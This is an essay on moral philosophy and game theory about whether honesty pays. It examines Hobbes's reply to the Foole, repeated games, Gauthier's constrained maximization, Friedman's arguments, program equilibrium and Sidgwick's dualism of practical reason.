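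Hobbes considers agreements in which the other party has already performed, or which some power can enforce. He sets aside promises between people who have no assurance that either will perform, since he thinks such promises do not bind. Suppose two men agree to guard each other's cattle on alternate nights, and the first has just taken his turn. The Foole would tell the second man not to take his.

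Hobbes replies that whether an act is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee. If a man does something likely to destroy him and a lucky accident saves him, he still acted unwisely. In a state of war, nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him, so no group would knowingly accept him or keep him. A group might let him in by mistake, but he cannot count on such mistakes to keep him safe. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to seize a kingdom, and that if he succeeds, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

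Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, explains the reply in terms of preferences. If the second man considers only this agreement, he does better by staying in bed. Once he considers the risk of losing his allies, he prefers to guard the cattle, and the first man, knowing this, can safely go first. Under a government, fear of punishment has the same effect. Zenzinger also reports Gauthier's complaint that someone who reasons like this shows no real restraint and is only taking a longer view of his own advantage. This complaint does not bear on whether honesty pays.

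Hobbes's reply is weakest at the word "declares", because a man who breaks a covenant secretly declares nothing. He also does not have to count on others making any particular mistake, because he can estimate how often people make them. For someone in a state of war, losing his allies may mean death, so even a small risk of discovery is too much. When less is at stake, whether it is rational to break the covenant depends on how likely discovery is and how much it would harm him.

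### Playing the coin game repeatedly

The coin game from the first section can make this precise. If both players show heads, each earns $2. If both show tails, each earns $1. If one shows tails and the other shows heads, the player who showed tails takes $3 from the other.

Now suppose that after every round, there is a probability *d* that the players will play another. A's partner shows heads until A shows tails, and from then on always shows tails. This is the equivalent of expelling A from the alliance. The next round takes place with probability *d*, the one after that with probability *d*², and so on, so the expected number of later rounds is:

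*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*)

If A always shows heads, he earns $2 now and $2 in every later round. If he shows tails now, he earns $3 now and $1 in every later round, since both players will then show tails. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when:

2 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Subtracting 2 + *d*/(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* must be at least 1/2. Cheating brings A an extra $1 immediately and costs him $1 in every later round, so it pays only if he expects fewer than one later round. Waiting a few rounds before cheating does not help, because he would face the same comparison then.

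So far, the partner always notices. In business, a loss can have an innocent explanation, so suppose that the partner notices any given defection only with probability *q*, and otherwise continues to show heads. A still gains $1 by cheating, but he now loses $1 in each later round only if his partner notices. Honesty pays when:

*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1

If *d* is 0.9, A expects nine later rounds, so *q* must be at least 1/9. If A cheats once and his partner doesn't notice, A faces the same choice again, so planning to keep cheating until his partner notices does no better.

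| Probability of another round (*d*) | Expected later rounds | Lowest *q* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1/99 |

Hobbes's reply is therefore stronger than it first looks. When two people expect to deal with each other nine more times, one who cheats can expect to lose more than they gain, even if there is a seven-in-eight chance that the victim would overlook it.

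But the result also depends on the partner. If the partner never retaliated, A would do best to show tails in every round and collect $3 each time. If the partner always showed tails, A would lose $3 by showing heads. A may not know which kind of partner he has. Suppose that *d* is 0.9, and that A's partner either retaliates as described or always shows tails. With a partner who retaliates, A expects $20 in total if he starts honestly and $12 if he cheats from the start. With a partner who always shows tails, A expects $6 if he shows heads once and then gives up, and $10 if he shows tails from the start. By starting honestly, A risks $4 to gain $8, which is worthwhile if at least one partner in three retaliates. An egoist in a society of cheats would have no such reason to be honest.

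### Last dealings and large prizes

If the players know which round will be the last, neither has anything to lose by showing tails in it. Both can foresee this, so showing heads in the second-to-last round would earn no later cooperation, and they show tails then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

People rarely know exactly when their dealings will end, but they often know that the end is near. A builder who is about to retire might think there is a 30 per cent chance of working for a client again. If he thinks the chance is the same after each job, he expects about 0.43 later jobs. At those odds in the coin game, he would gain $1 by cheating and lose about 43 cents on average.

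An unusually large gain from cheating has a similar effect. Suppose A can gain an extra $20 by cheating in one round, instead of the usual $1. With *d* at 0.9, he loses only $9 in later rounds, even if his partner is certain to notice. Similarly, a bookkeeper may be scrupulous for years because she wants to keep her job, and then get the chance to steal more than the job is worth.

The Foole's example of seizing a kingdom by rebellion is the extreme case. Hobbes answers that rebellions usually fail, but the odds of success are sometimes good. Henry IV of England deposed Richard II in 1399. He then faced several revolts, as Hobbes would have predicted, but he died a king and his son succeeded him.

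### Unseen acts and victims who cannot retaliate

If *q* is zero, a player in the coin game does better by cheating than by being honest, however many rounds remain. The ring of Gyges makes *q* zero, and *q* is also zero when a client will never notice that he has overpaid by $500. Cheating can also be profitable when discovery is possible but unlikely. Even if two people expect to deal with each other 99 more times, one of them would profit by cheating if the chance of discovery were one in 200.

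A defender of honesty can reply that people are bad at judging these chances, especially when they want the money. This is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error, but someone who does so will cheat less often rather than never.

Being discovered also does a wrongdoer no harm if nobody will do anything about it. A shopkeeper can overcharge tourists who will never come back, and a carer can steal from a patient with dementia. Huemer's buffalo cannot retaliate either. Hobbes tells people to accept one another as equals, but part of his reason is that people who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. This gives the strong no reason to offer equal terms to people who are too weak to refuse worse ones.

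Third parties sometimes retaliate on a victim's behalf. Relatives may complain, courts may award damages, and customers may stay away from a shop that cheats tourists. But this protects only victims whom other people are willing to defend. Slaveholders needed allies, so they had a reason to be honest with each other, but this gave them no reason to free the people they enslaved. They could keep their word to one another, enjoy excellent reputations and still grow rich from the labour of people whom their neighbours also exploited.

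### Large groups

Gauthier's example, adapted from Russell Hardin, shows why cooperation is difficult in groups. Each of ten people can pay $5 towards something that benefits everyone, and each contribution is worth $1 to every member of the group, including the contributor. If all ten contribute, each pays $5 and receives $10, for a gain of $5. If nobody contributes, nobody gains.

Suppose that *n* of the other nine people contribute. Someone who also contributes receives *n* + 1 dollars and pays $5, for a net gain of *n* − 4 dollars. Someone who does not contribute gains *n* dollars. Each person is therefore $4 better off keeping his money, whatever the others do. All ten reason this way, so no one contributes, and each misses the $5 he would have gained if everyone had. Gauthier credits the economist Mancur Olson with exposing the general mistake of assuming that a group of rational people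 will pursue their common interest just as one rational person pursues his own.

Repetition seems to solve the problem here too. Suppose that the group will meet again with probability *d*, and that everyone stops contributing for good as soon as one person fails to pay. Someone who always contributes expects 5/(1 − *d*) dollars in total, while someone who withholds his money gets $9 once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when 5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 9, or *d* ≥ 4/9, which is slightly lower than the 1/2 needed in the coin game.

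The threat to end the scheme if someone stops paying is hard to believe. In the coin game, a player who has met a cheat protects himself by showing tails, but in the group, punishing a cheat means giving up money. If one person stops paying and the other nine carry on, he gains $9 a round and each of them still gains $4, which they would all lose by ending the scheme.

Larger groups also make it harder to see who has done their part. Ten neighbours may know who did not contribute to the flood wall, but nobody can tell whose exhaust fumes made a city's air worse. Gauthier remarks that even a government that spent its money wisely would need a tax service to collect it.

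Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign who makes the punishment greater than the benefit of breaking an agreement. In the ten-person example, a fine of more than $4 for everyone who withholds would make it worthwhile to contribute. If the sovereign caught only half of them, the fine would have to be more than $8. This could work even if nobody cared about anyone else. But somebody has to pay the fine collectors, who also need a reason not to take bribes.

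Hobbes thinks people must also give up nearly all their rights to have a sovereign. Gauthier argues that everyone would do better if they could keep their agreements without one. Zenzinger replies on Hobbes's behalf that this is an objection only if people can keep their agreements without a sovereign, which Hobbes could deny.

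## The view that it pays to be someone who would not cheat

Gauthier came to think that self-interested people could keep their agreements without a sovereign, but in 1967 he had written that considerations of advantage could never "of themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage". On this view, keeping a promise that benefits a person in the end is no real sacrifice, and self-interest gives her no reason to keep one that does not. In his 1983 lectures, Gauthier quoted the 1967 sentence and said that he had been wrong. He still assumed that each person wants to do as well for herself as possible, but he now considered which dispositions, or settled ways of choosing, benefit her, and not only which acts do.

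### From acts to dispositions

Two egoists who play the coin game end up with $1 each instead of $2, though neither has miscalculated. Gauthier accepts that an egoist makes the most of his opportunities, but argues that being an egoist worsens the opportunities he gets. Other people decide how to treat him partly by predicting how he will treat them.

A straightforward maximizer always picks the act that is best for him, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more, and defects against everyone else. Suppose that both can tell how another person is disposed. Two constrained maximizers will show each other heads and earn $2 each. A straightforward maximizer would earn $3 by showing tails to someone who showed heads, but a constrained maximizer recognizes him and shows tails too, so they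 earn $1 each. Two straightforward maximizers also earn $1 each. The constrained maximizer therefore never earns less than the straightforward one, and she earns more whenever she meets another constrained maximizer.

A constrained maximizer cooperates only under two conditions, set out in the full definition that Mintoff (1993) quotes in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. She is willing to join a plan only if it would leave her no worse off than if everyone went their own way, and would give her something close to what she would get from a fair bargain. She does her part only if, given how likely the others are to do theirs, she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. In the coin game, she therefore shows heads only if the chance that her partner will do so is above 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent, she would average 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $3 = $1, which is what mutual tails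 would give her.

This argument differs from Hobbes's reply to the Foole. In a repeated game, the partner rewards honesty afterwards, by continuing to cooperate. Gauthier imagines people who know that they will face such a choice only once in their lives, so a reputation is no use to them. A constrained maximizer still does better than a straightforward one if her partner can see what she is like. Her reward comes first, when her partner decides to trust her. She gets nothing more for honoring that trust, so she gives up a dollar by showing heads. Gauthier describes choosing this disposition as the egoist's "last act as an egoist". Philosophers still dispute the separate question of whether it is rational for her to go through with the sacrifice when the moment comes.

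The argument also depends on other people choosing whom to cooperate with. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two competing arguments that Gauthier considered about fully transparent people. The first favours straightforward maximizers. If others are going to cooperate, a straightforward maximizer gets $3 and a constrained one gets $2. If they are not, both get $1. So the straightforward maximizer does better on average, whatever the chance that others will cooperate. Gauthier answered that the chance is not the same for both, because transparent people would cooperate with the constrained maximizer and not with the straightforward one. But in a town where everyone cooperated with everybody, the chance would be the same, and the straightforward maximizer would earn $3 every time.

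A straightforward maximizer could also pretend to be a constrained one, and Gauthier concedes that this will sometimes be the best policy. But when other people would see through the pretence, or keeping it up would be too great a strain, the surest way to get the benefits of seeming honest is to be honest. How often this happens depends on how well people can read each other.

### How well people need to read each other

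Parfit had pointed out that an early version of the argument treated people as transparent. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) therefore assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He then worked out how accurate those judgements have to be for the argument to work.

Gauthier gives exploiting someone a value of 1 and being exploited a value of 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u*₂ to each person, and no cooperation is worth a smaller amount, *u*₁. Constrained maximizers make up a share *r* of the population, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, the straightforward one deceives and exploits the other with probability *q*. Otherwise, nobody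 cooperates and each person gets *u*₁.

A constrained maximizer therefore gains *u*₂ − *u*₁ with probability *rp*, and loses *u*₁ with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. On average, she gets:

*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*q* × *u*₁

A straightforward maximizer gets *u*₁ unless he manages to exploit a constrained one, which gives him an extra 1 − *u*₁. On average, he gets:

*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁)

Her average is higher than his when:

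*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)]

If *u*₂ is 2/3 and *u*₁ is 1/3, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, or 1/*r* − 1. Constraint is then in the agent's interest when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

The coin game has harsher payoffs. Each player gets $1 without cooperation. Cooperation adds only $1 to that, exploiting someone adds $2, and being exploited costs $4. The same reasoning gives *p*/*q* > 2 + 4(1 − *r*)/*r*.

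| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed, if *u*₂ = 2/3 and *u*₁ = 1/3 | *p*/*q* must exceed, in the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 38 |

Gauthier imagines a population split evenly between constrained and straightforward maximizers. Constrained maximizers cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other (*p*) and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers (*q*). That makes *p*/*q* about 3.3, just above the 3 that constrained maximizers need to do better than straightforward ones. A constrained maximizer averages a utility of 0.411, and a straightforward one 0.400. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer and *p* and *q* stay the same, a constrained maximizer averages 0.296 and a straightforward one 0.347. The constrained maximizer would then do better to refuse every deal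 and get 0.333.

The requirement rises because she meets more people who could fool her. When *r* is 0.1, she meets nine straightforward maximizers for every person like herself. Honest people in a dishonest society therefore have to be much better judges of character than honest people elsewhere, or else avoid dealing with strangers. Avoiding strangers may be easier. The requirement depends on the share of constrained maximizers among the people she deals with, so if she can find a circle where half the members are honest, she needs a *p*/*q* of 3 instead of 11. People who do business only with relatives or members of their own church may have this in mind.

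Even when nearly everyone is honest, constraint benefits a person only if *p*/*q* is above 2. Someone who can only guess who is honest will trust cheats as readily as honest people, so *p* will be no higher than *q*, and that person will not benefit from constraint. The argument therefore depends on people's ability to detect dispositions, which the economist Robert Frank also made central to his account of why honest people prosper.

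Gauthier's calculation leaves out one kind of mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximizer trusts another who wrongly takes her for a cheat. Suppose that two constrained maximizers play the coin game, and each independently recognises the other with probability *c*. Both show heads with probability *c*² and earn $2 each. Both show tails with probability (1 − *c*)² and earn $1 each. Otherwise, one takes $3 from the other, so their average is zero. Overall, they average 2*c*² + (1 − *c*)² dollars each, which is more than $1 only if *c* is above 2/3. If they recognise each other only six times in ten, they average 88 cents, and would do better by never trusting anyone.

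Franssen also argues that Gauthier's reasoning may work only for a single person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. Gauthier's formula takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. With *p*/*q* at 3.3, constraint is advantageous only if more than three people in seven are already constrained. Below that, a rational newcomer would become a straightforward maximizer, which would lower *r* further. Gauthier claims that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable, and compares this to the biologist Robert Trivers's claim that a population of reciprocal altruists would be genetically stable. That may be right, but with these numbers a population of straightforward maximizers would be stable too, because nobody in it would gain by being the first to change.

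### Why employers pay for honesty

The economist David Friedman makes a similar argument about hiring in *The Rational Bully*. Suppose that a dishonest bookkeeper could steal $3,000 a year, and that the effort of stealing it and covering it up costs her the equivalent of $500, leaving her a gain of $2,500. Her employer loses the $3,000 and spends perhaps another $1,000 monitoring her. If he could read minds, he would pay up to $4,000 a year more for someone who would never steal. Any premium above $2,500 would make honesty the more profitable disposition.

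Employers can't read minds, but Friedman thinks that people's preferences are partly visible, as if written on their foreheads in "somewhat blurry crayon". Their voices, faces and movements reveal what they want. A liar has to work out what suits his real preferences and also how to look like the person he is pretending to be. Most people are bad at doing both at once, so they find it easier to seem honest if they are honest.

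Honesty can pay even if employers judge character quite imprecisely. Suppose they pay a premium of $3,500 a year to applicants they think are honest, and let only those people handle money. A thief who gets the job makes $6,000 a year from the premium and theft together. Honest applicants then do better on average if they are more than about 1.7 times as likely as thieves to get the job.

Friedman does not expect everyone to become honest. If everyone did, employers would stop checking, and a moderately competent liar could collect the premium and keep what he stole. As liars become more common, employers watch more closely and lying becomes less profitable. He thinks the number of dishonest people will settle at a level that makes just enough checking worthwhile to keep that number stable. The best con men will still make a living, but "for most of the rest of us, honesty pays".

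This is a good argument for being honest in ordinary dealings, but it does not rule out being willing to cheat in rare cases. A bookkeeper might, for example, be willing to steal $1 million if she could do it undetected, but never less. If she has a one in 10,000 chance each year of getting that opportunity, her willingness costs her employer about $100 a year on average, and no interview would reveal it. She may not know about it herself. Someone who was honest except when using a magic ring would earn nearly the whole premium for honesty.

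### Leaked plans and open code

Game theorists have also studied people who can detect a plan before anyone carries it out. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass consider players who believe that others might find out if they change their plans. Suppose that A and B both intend to show heads in the coin game. If A switches to tails, there is a probability *k* that B will find out in time and switch too. A then gets $1 with probability *k* and $3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*k* dollars. Heads gives him $2, so he should stick to heads if *k* is at least 1/2.

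A could be a straightforward maximizer here. He shows heads because he fears a leak, just as the Foole would keep a covenant if he feared discovery. A would need Gauthier's disposition only if B could see what sort of person he was but could not react to a late change of plan.

Computer programs can be completely transparent to each other, since one can read another's code. In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A conditional cooperator could run the other program to find out what it will do, but two programs that did this would keep running each other and never choose. Constrained maximizers face a similar circle if each will cooperate only if the other will. One solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both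 players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But the program also defects against an equally cooperative program whose text differs from its own by even a comma.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate even if their texts differ, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. He showed that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they both cooperate is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of that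 statement, and with enough time both programs find it.

No program can exploit FairBot, but some can do better than it does. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates with FairBot and defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. So even among completely transparent agents, an agent can gain by exploiting those who cooperate unconditionally. A constrained maximizer would not do this, since she cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate. But she has no self-interested reason to spare unconditional cooperators, because they would cooperate with her anyway.

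### People with nothing to offer

Gauthier expects rational cooperators to tell the truth, keep promises, show gratitude and help those who help them. He does not expect all of traditional morality to survive, and thinks it may be only a "ragbag of views".

The argument fails to justify some ordinary moral duties, including any duty to people whose cooperation is worthless. Like Hobbes's reply to the Foole, it gives the strong no reason to spare them. Gauthier accepted this consequence and wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

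Having something to offer may not be enough either. Suppose a landowner earns $1,000 a year in rent from a family who cannot resist him, and could earn $5,000 by driving them out and digging a quarry. If the family can't afford to pay more than $5,000, he gains nothing by bargaining with them, so even a constrained maximizer would evict them. If they could pay $6,000, he would negotiate. Whether they can stay depends on how much they can pay, regardless of how much eviction would harm them.

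How much protection people get also depends on how well they spot liars. A trusting person is less protected than a suspicious one, and nobody is protected against a perfect liar.

Gauthier hoped that people who cooperate on fair terms would come to care about each other, as the members of an orchestra might. That is plausible, and people who care about a colleague may also look after her elderly father. But neither affection nor retaliation by third parties protects people whom nobody cares about.

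### Threats

A reputation for being dangerous can benefit someone when others cannot refuse to deal with him. Friedman describes a big, tough man who lets everyone know that he will beat up anybody who disrespects him, and gradually counts more and more things as disrespect. Fighting is risky, but he seldom has to do it because most people give way. His aggressive character works as a commitment, much as the bookkeeper's honesty does. He benefits from being someone who would fight even when fighting was a mistake.

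Bullying becomes less profitable as more people try it. Suppose that a bully gains $10 from everyone who backs down and loses $90, on average, when he meets another bully. If bullies make up a share *b* of the population, they break even when 10(1 − *b*) = 90*b*, which is when one person in ten is a bully. If longer prison sentences raise the average loss to $190, the break-even share falls to one in twenty. Friedman concludes that punishment can deter bar fights, even though the fighters seem to act irrationally.

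Friedman thinks that bullying benefits the bully less in a market society because people can walk away from him. An employer, for example, won't hire a man who threatens to hit him. Friedman therefore predicts that people will be nicer in societies where they choose their own jobs and spouses than in planned economies or traditional societies. He gives no data for this prediction, but his argument could explain why a man might be charming to his customers and terrorise his children, who cannot leave.

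Threats can also distort the terms on which people cooperate. Suppose two farmers would each make $100 if they left each other alone. If the stronger one raids the weaker one, he ends up with $140 and she ends up with $40, and the fighting destroys the other $20. If they then make peace and split the $20 this saves equally, he gets $150 and she gets $50. Both are better off than during the raids, but she is in effect paying him $50 not to rob her.

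Gauthier excludes such bargains with a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. It forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off than she would have been without them, unless they must to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The farmers must therefore bargain from $100 each.

He argues that self-interested people would respect this rule because constrained maximizers refuse to cooperate on unfair terms. Others have less reason to try to exploit a person who holds out for fair terms than one who accepts any terms better than nothing. He imagines masters and slaves who agree to replace the whip with voluntary service. Once the whips are gone, he says, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

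Gauthier also gives two reasons for ignoring threats in the bargain. First, carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, so a rational person would not do it. This fits badly with the rest of his theory. If people can commit themselves to keeping promises that have turned out to be against their interests, they can also commit themselves to carrying out threats that are against their interests, and Gauthier himself applied his argument to nuclear deterrence. Second, threats are wasteful, so both sides would do better without them. That is true if both sides are equally good at making threats, but the stronger farmer gets $150 if his raids count in the bargain and only $100 if they do not.

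Holding out for fair terms is a better answer, but the stronger farmer can hold out too. If the weaker farmer refuses to accept less than $100 and he refuses to accept less than $150, the raids continue, and he can live on $140 for much longer than she can live on $40. Gauthier needs to explain why the stronger farmer should be the one to give way. It is not enough to say that her terms are fair, because an egoist does not care whether terms are fair.

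Gauthier also has to explain why a rational person would keep to terms that nobody actually agreed to, but that ideally rational people would have agreed on from a fair starting point. Where landlords take two-thirds of the harvest, a tenant gets a farm by being someone who will reliably hand over two-thirds, whatever ideally rational people would have agreed. In 2013, Gauthier replied that following the ideal terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. The tenants might well want that, but the landlords are better off under the existing terms.

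## The view that duty and interest diverge and reason cannot choose

Sidgwick, who taught philosophy at Cambridge, had concluded a century before the landlords' case that duty and interest sometimes diverge. He accepted this "slowly and reluctantly", after examining the rewards and penalties that might make right conduct serve a person's interest. He compared that interest, measured by pleasure and pain, first with the duties of ordinary morality and then with those of utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce as much happiness as possible, counting everybody's equally.

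### Law and reputation

Sidgwick begins by conceding that people who treat others well are generally happier for it in any tolerable society, but he doubts that this is true every time and for everyone.

In an orderly country, the law makes serious open crime imprudent. But Sidgwick points out that the risk of discovery is sometimes small enough to make a secret crime prudent, and that some very harmful conduct is legal or carries a penalty smaller than the profit. An egoist can also profit from disorder. A society of rational egoists would tend to stay peaceful, since they would all see how much a revolution would destroy. But most people are not rational egoists, so revolutions happen, and a cool and skilful person can gain more wealth and power from one than he could hope for in peacetime.

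Reputation fills some of the gaps that the law leaves. Honest and useful people can charge more for their services, and others want to please them and tend to copy them. Sidgwick calls this the Principle of Reciprocity and thinks it is enough to make an egoist punctual, truthful, hard-working and good-humoured. But it rewards people for appearing useful, whether or not they are. It also rewards some vices, since an employer may value a manager who is a little unscrupulous on the firm's behalf. Like Hobbes's reply to the Foole, it gives people little reason to treat the poor and feeble well.

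Sidgwick admits that nobody could be happy if everyone detested them. But disapproval loses much of its force once even a minority dissents, and successful usurpers usually have a crowd cheering them. Professions can also protect their members from disapproval. His examples are bribery among politicians, untruthfulness among priests and advocates, and fraud among tradesmen. A grocer who gives full weight when other grocers do not loses money, and the people he associates with may think him eccentric. Sidgwick thinks most civilised societies have a strict code that people profess in public and a laxer one that they enforce.

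Sanctions can even punish people for doing right. A few people may see that a practice is wrong long before the law or public opinion changes. In 1850, the United States made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. A Georgian who hid a fugitive in his barn also risked the hatred of his neighbours. The more effective the law and public opinion were, the more he stood to lose by doing his duty. Cases like his are therefore harder to answer for anyone who relies on those sanctions to make virtue serve self-interest.

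### Conscience and sympathy

If virtue is always in a person's interest, then conscience must make up for whatever the person loses by doing their duty. Sidgwick's example of the soldier who stays at his post and dies already counts against this, and he adds a believer who faces a painful death for a persecuted religion but could save himself by pretending to convert. Some believers who did this might feel guilty enough afterwards to wish they had died, but the coincidence thesis requires that everyone who ever has such a duty would feel this way, which Sidgwick calls an extravagant assumption. He thinks the same about smaller sacrifices that take away a large share of people's ordinary happiness.

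Sidgwick holds that an egoist can feel guilty even though he thinks it reasonable to put his own interest first, because feelings can outlast the beliefs that once supported them. People who give up the morality they grew up with often still dislike what it forbade, and an egoist's neighbours would reinforce such feelings by praising and blaming him. He would even have reason to encourage these feelings up to a point, though Sidgwick denies that he could let them take complete control.

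Other utilitarians relied more on sympathy. Sidgwick agrees that most people would be happier if they cared more about others, and he thinks no imprudence is more flagrant than selfishness. Selfish people soon tire of their pleasures, and they miss the special pleasure of helping someone they love. But few people would find life worthless after saving themselves at a stranger's expense. People also usually feel strong sympathy only for a small circle, so it can work against duty. A father who ought to risk his life for his city may stay at home because he loves his children. Some of the most useful work is also painful to sympathetic people. A nurse who feels the suffering of patients she cannot cure would probably be happier in another job, even though their gratitude gives her some pleasure.

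### Why utilitarians face a wider gap

Sidgwick was a utilitarian, and he admits that this makes his problem worse. Suppose a woman has saved $1,000 for a holiday, and the money would do far more for a poor family than the holiday would do for her. Ordinary morality permits her to take the holiday. Utilitarianism requires her to give the money away, but her neighbours will not think less of her if she keeps it, so she has little to gain by giving.

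When utilitarianism conflicts with an accepted moral rule, public opinion discourages the utilitarian from doing what she believes is her duty. Suppose she has promised a dying friend to pass on $10,000 to his rich nephew. Nobody else knows about the money, and she decides a hospital would make much better use of it. If she gives it to the hospital and her neighbours find out, they will probably call her a thief.

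Sidgwick thinks a convinced utilitarian will respond by trying to change society. Better laws, better-directed praise and blame, and better moral education would all bring interest closer to duty. He describes two ways they could coincide completely. People might agree about morality as they do about mathematics, with laws that reflected this agreement and police who caught every offender. Or everyone's moral feelings might become so strong that nobody needed the police. A ring of invisibility would bring back the conflict only in the society that relied on police. But an egoist has to decide how to act in existing society, which is like neither of these.

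### Two principles that both seem self-evident

Even if virtue sometimes goes against a person's interest, it does not follow that virtue goes against reason. Many philosophers would say that people should simply do their duty. Sidgwick was not satisfied with that answer, and he explained why in a lecture note printed after his death.

Sidgwick had learnt from John Stuart Mill that everyone seeks their own happiness and that everyone ought to seek the general happiness. Mill persuasively used the same word for both, and Sidgwick did not at first notice the conflict between them. When he did, he asked why he should give up his own happiness for other people's. Mill had called such sacrifices heroic, but Sidgwick did not want to be a hero out of "blind habit", and he needed to see that the sacrifice was right.

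Sidgwick turned to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Sidgwick accepted this but noticed that an egoist could accept it too. An egoist who takes the last place in a lifeboat can agree that anyone else in his position should take it. He would like another man in that position to give up the place to him, but he would not expect it. Sidgwick then reread Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, and was surprised to find that Butler too had treated a person's own happiness as "a manifest obligation".

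Sidgwick ended up accepting two principles. The first is that it is reasonable to do whatever most promotes everyone's happiness, even at one's own expense. He says he sees this as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic or geometry. The second is that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. He supports this by saying that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". A person is concerned with the quality of his own life in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's, and Sidgwick does not see how to prove that this should make no difference to the person's ultimate aim.

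Sidgwick has an argument against some egoists. If a man says that his happiness is good from everyone's point of view, he has to explain why other people's happiness is not equally good. But the egoist can avoid the argument by saying only that he has reason to pursue his own happiness, as everyone else has reason to pursue theirs. Sidgwick thinks the only rational way to persuade such an egoist to aim at everyone's happiness is to show him that he will benefit from it.

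Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, argues that this dualism of practical reason is hard even to state coherently. Sidgwick thinks the two principles conflict only if duty and interest diverge. But if each principle is that only one kind of good gives people reasons, the two contradict each other even in a world where virtue is always in a person's interest. If each is only that one kind of good gives people some reason, they never contradict each other, and people can weigh the reasons on both sides.

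Skorupski discusses David Phillips's proposal that reason requires people to do both what is best for themselves and what is best for everyone, but that when they cannot do both, what they ought to do is indeterminate. This resembles a firm with two equal directors, whose orders bind the staff only when the directors agree. Skorupski objects that if an act is rational because it is best for the agent, it is hard to see why it should stop being rational when it is worse for others. Unlike the rules that limit directors' powers, the rules of reason were not written by anyone.

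### What would be lost

Sidgwick says that if the two principles conflict and nothing reconciles them, people would have to give up the idea of making morality completely rational, but not morality itself. They would still want others to follow rules that make society happier, partly out of self-interest and partly because of sympathy and their upbringing. In ordinary cases, where duty and interest agree, they would still have decisive reason to do their duty.

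The loss comes in the rarer cases where people can see that duty and interest conflict. In those cases, he says, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger group of non-rational impulses would decide the matter. The believer would die if his loyalty were stronger than his fear, and otherwise he would pretend to convert.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, take Sidgwick to have concluded that it is rational to follow either principle. Sidgwick's own wording is bleaker, because it implies that someone who holds this view has no rational support for either choice. He even thought that such a contradiction would suggest that people's apparent insight into what is reasonable is an illusion. Still, the owner of Gyges' ring cannot claim that reason supports his stealing, just as an honest man cannot claim that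 it supports his refusal to steal.

The first edition of the book ended more dramatically. In its last paragraph, which MacKie (1992) quotes in *Sidgwick's pessimism*, Sidgwick wrote that without a belief in a perfect moral order, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". He cut most of this paragraph from the second edition after readers objected to it, but he kept the argument.

### A moral order that rewards virtue

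The traditional solution was that God ensures that virtue is in the agent's interest. Sidgwick writes in *Hedonism and ultimate good* that Christianity settled the long conflict between virtue and pleasure by moving the fullest realisation of both to another world. Butler taught that duty and interest mostly coincide in this life and always do if one counts the next. William Paley, an English clergyman whose textbook appeared in 1785, went further and made the hope of everlasting happiness part of his definition of virtue. On his view, a prudent person considers what he will gain or lose in this world, and a dutiful person also considers the world to come.

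Kant gave God a different role. He thought people must do their duty because it is their duty, so he did not need a reward to make doing it rational. But he also thought reason requires people to promote what he called the highest good, in which everyone is virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be. Because he thought people could not bring this about by themselves, he concluded that they must assume, as a matter of practical faith, that God exists and the soul is immortal.

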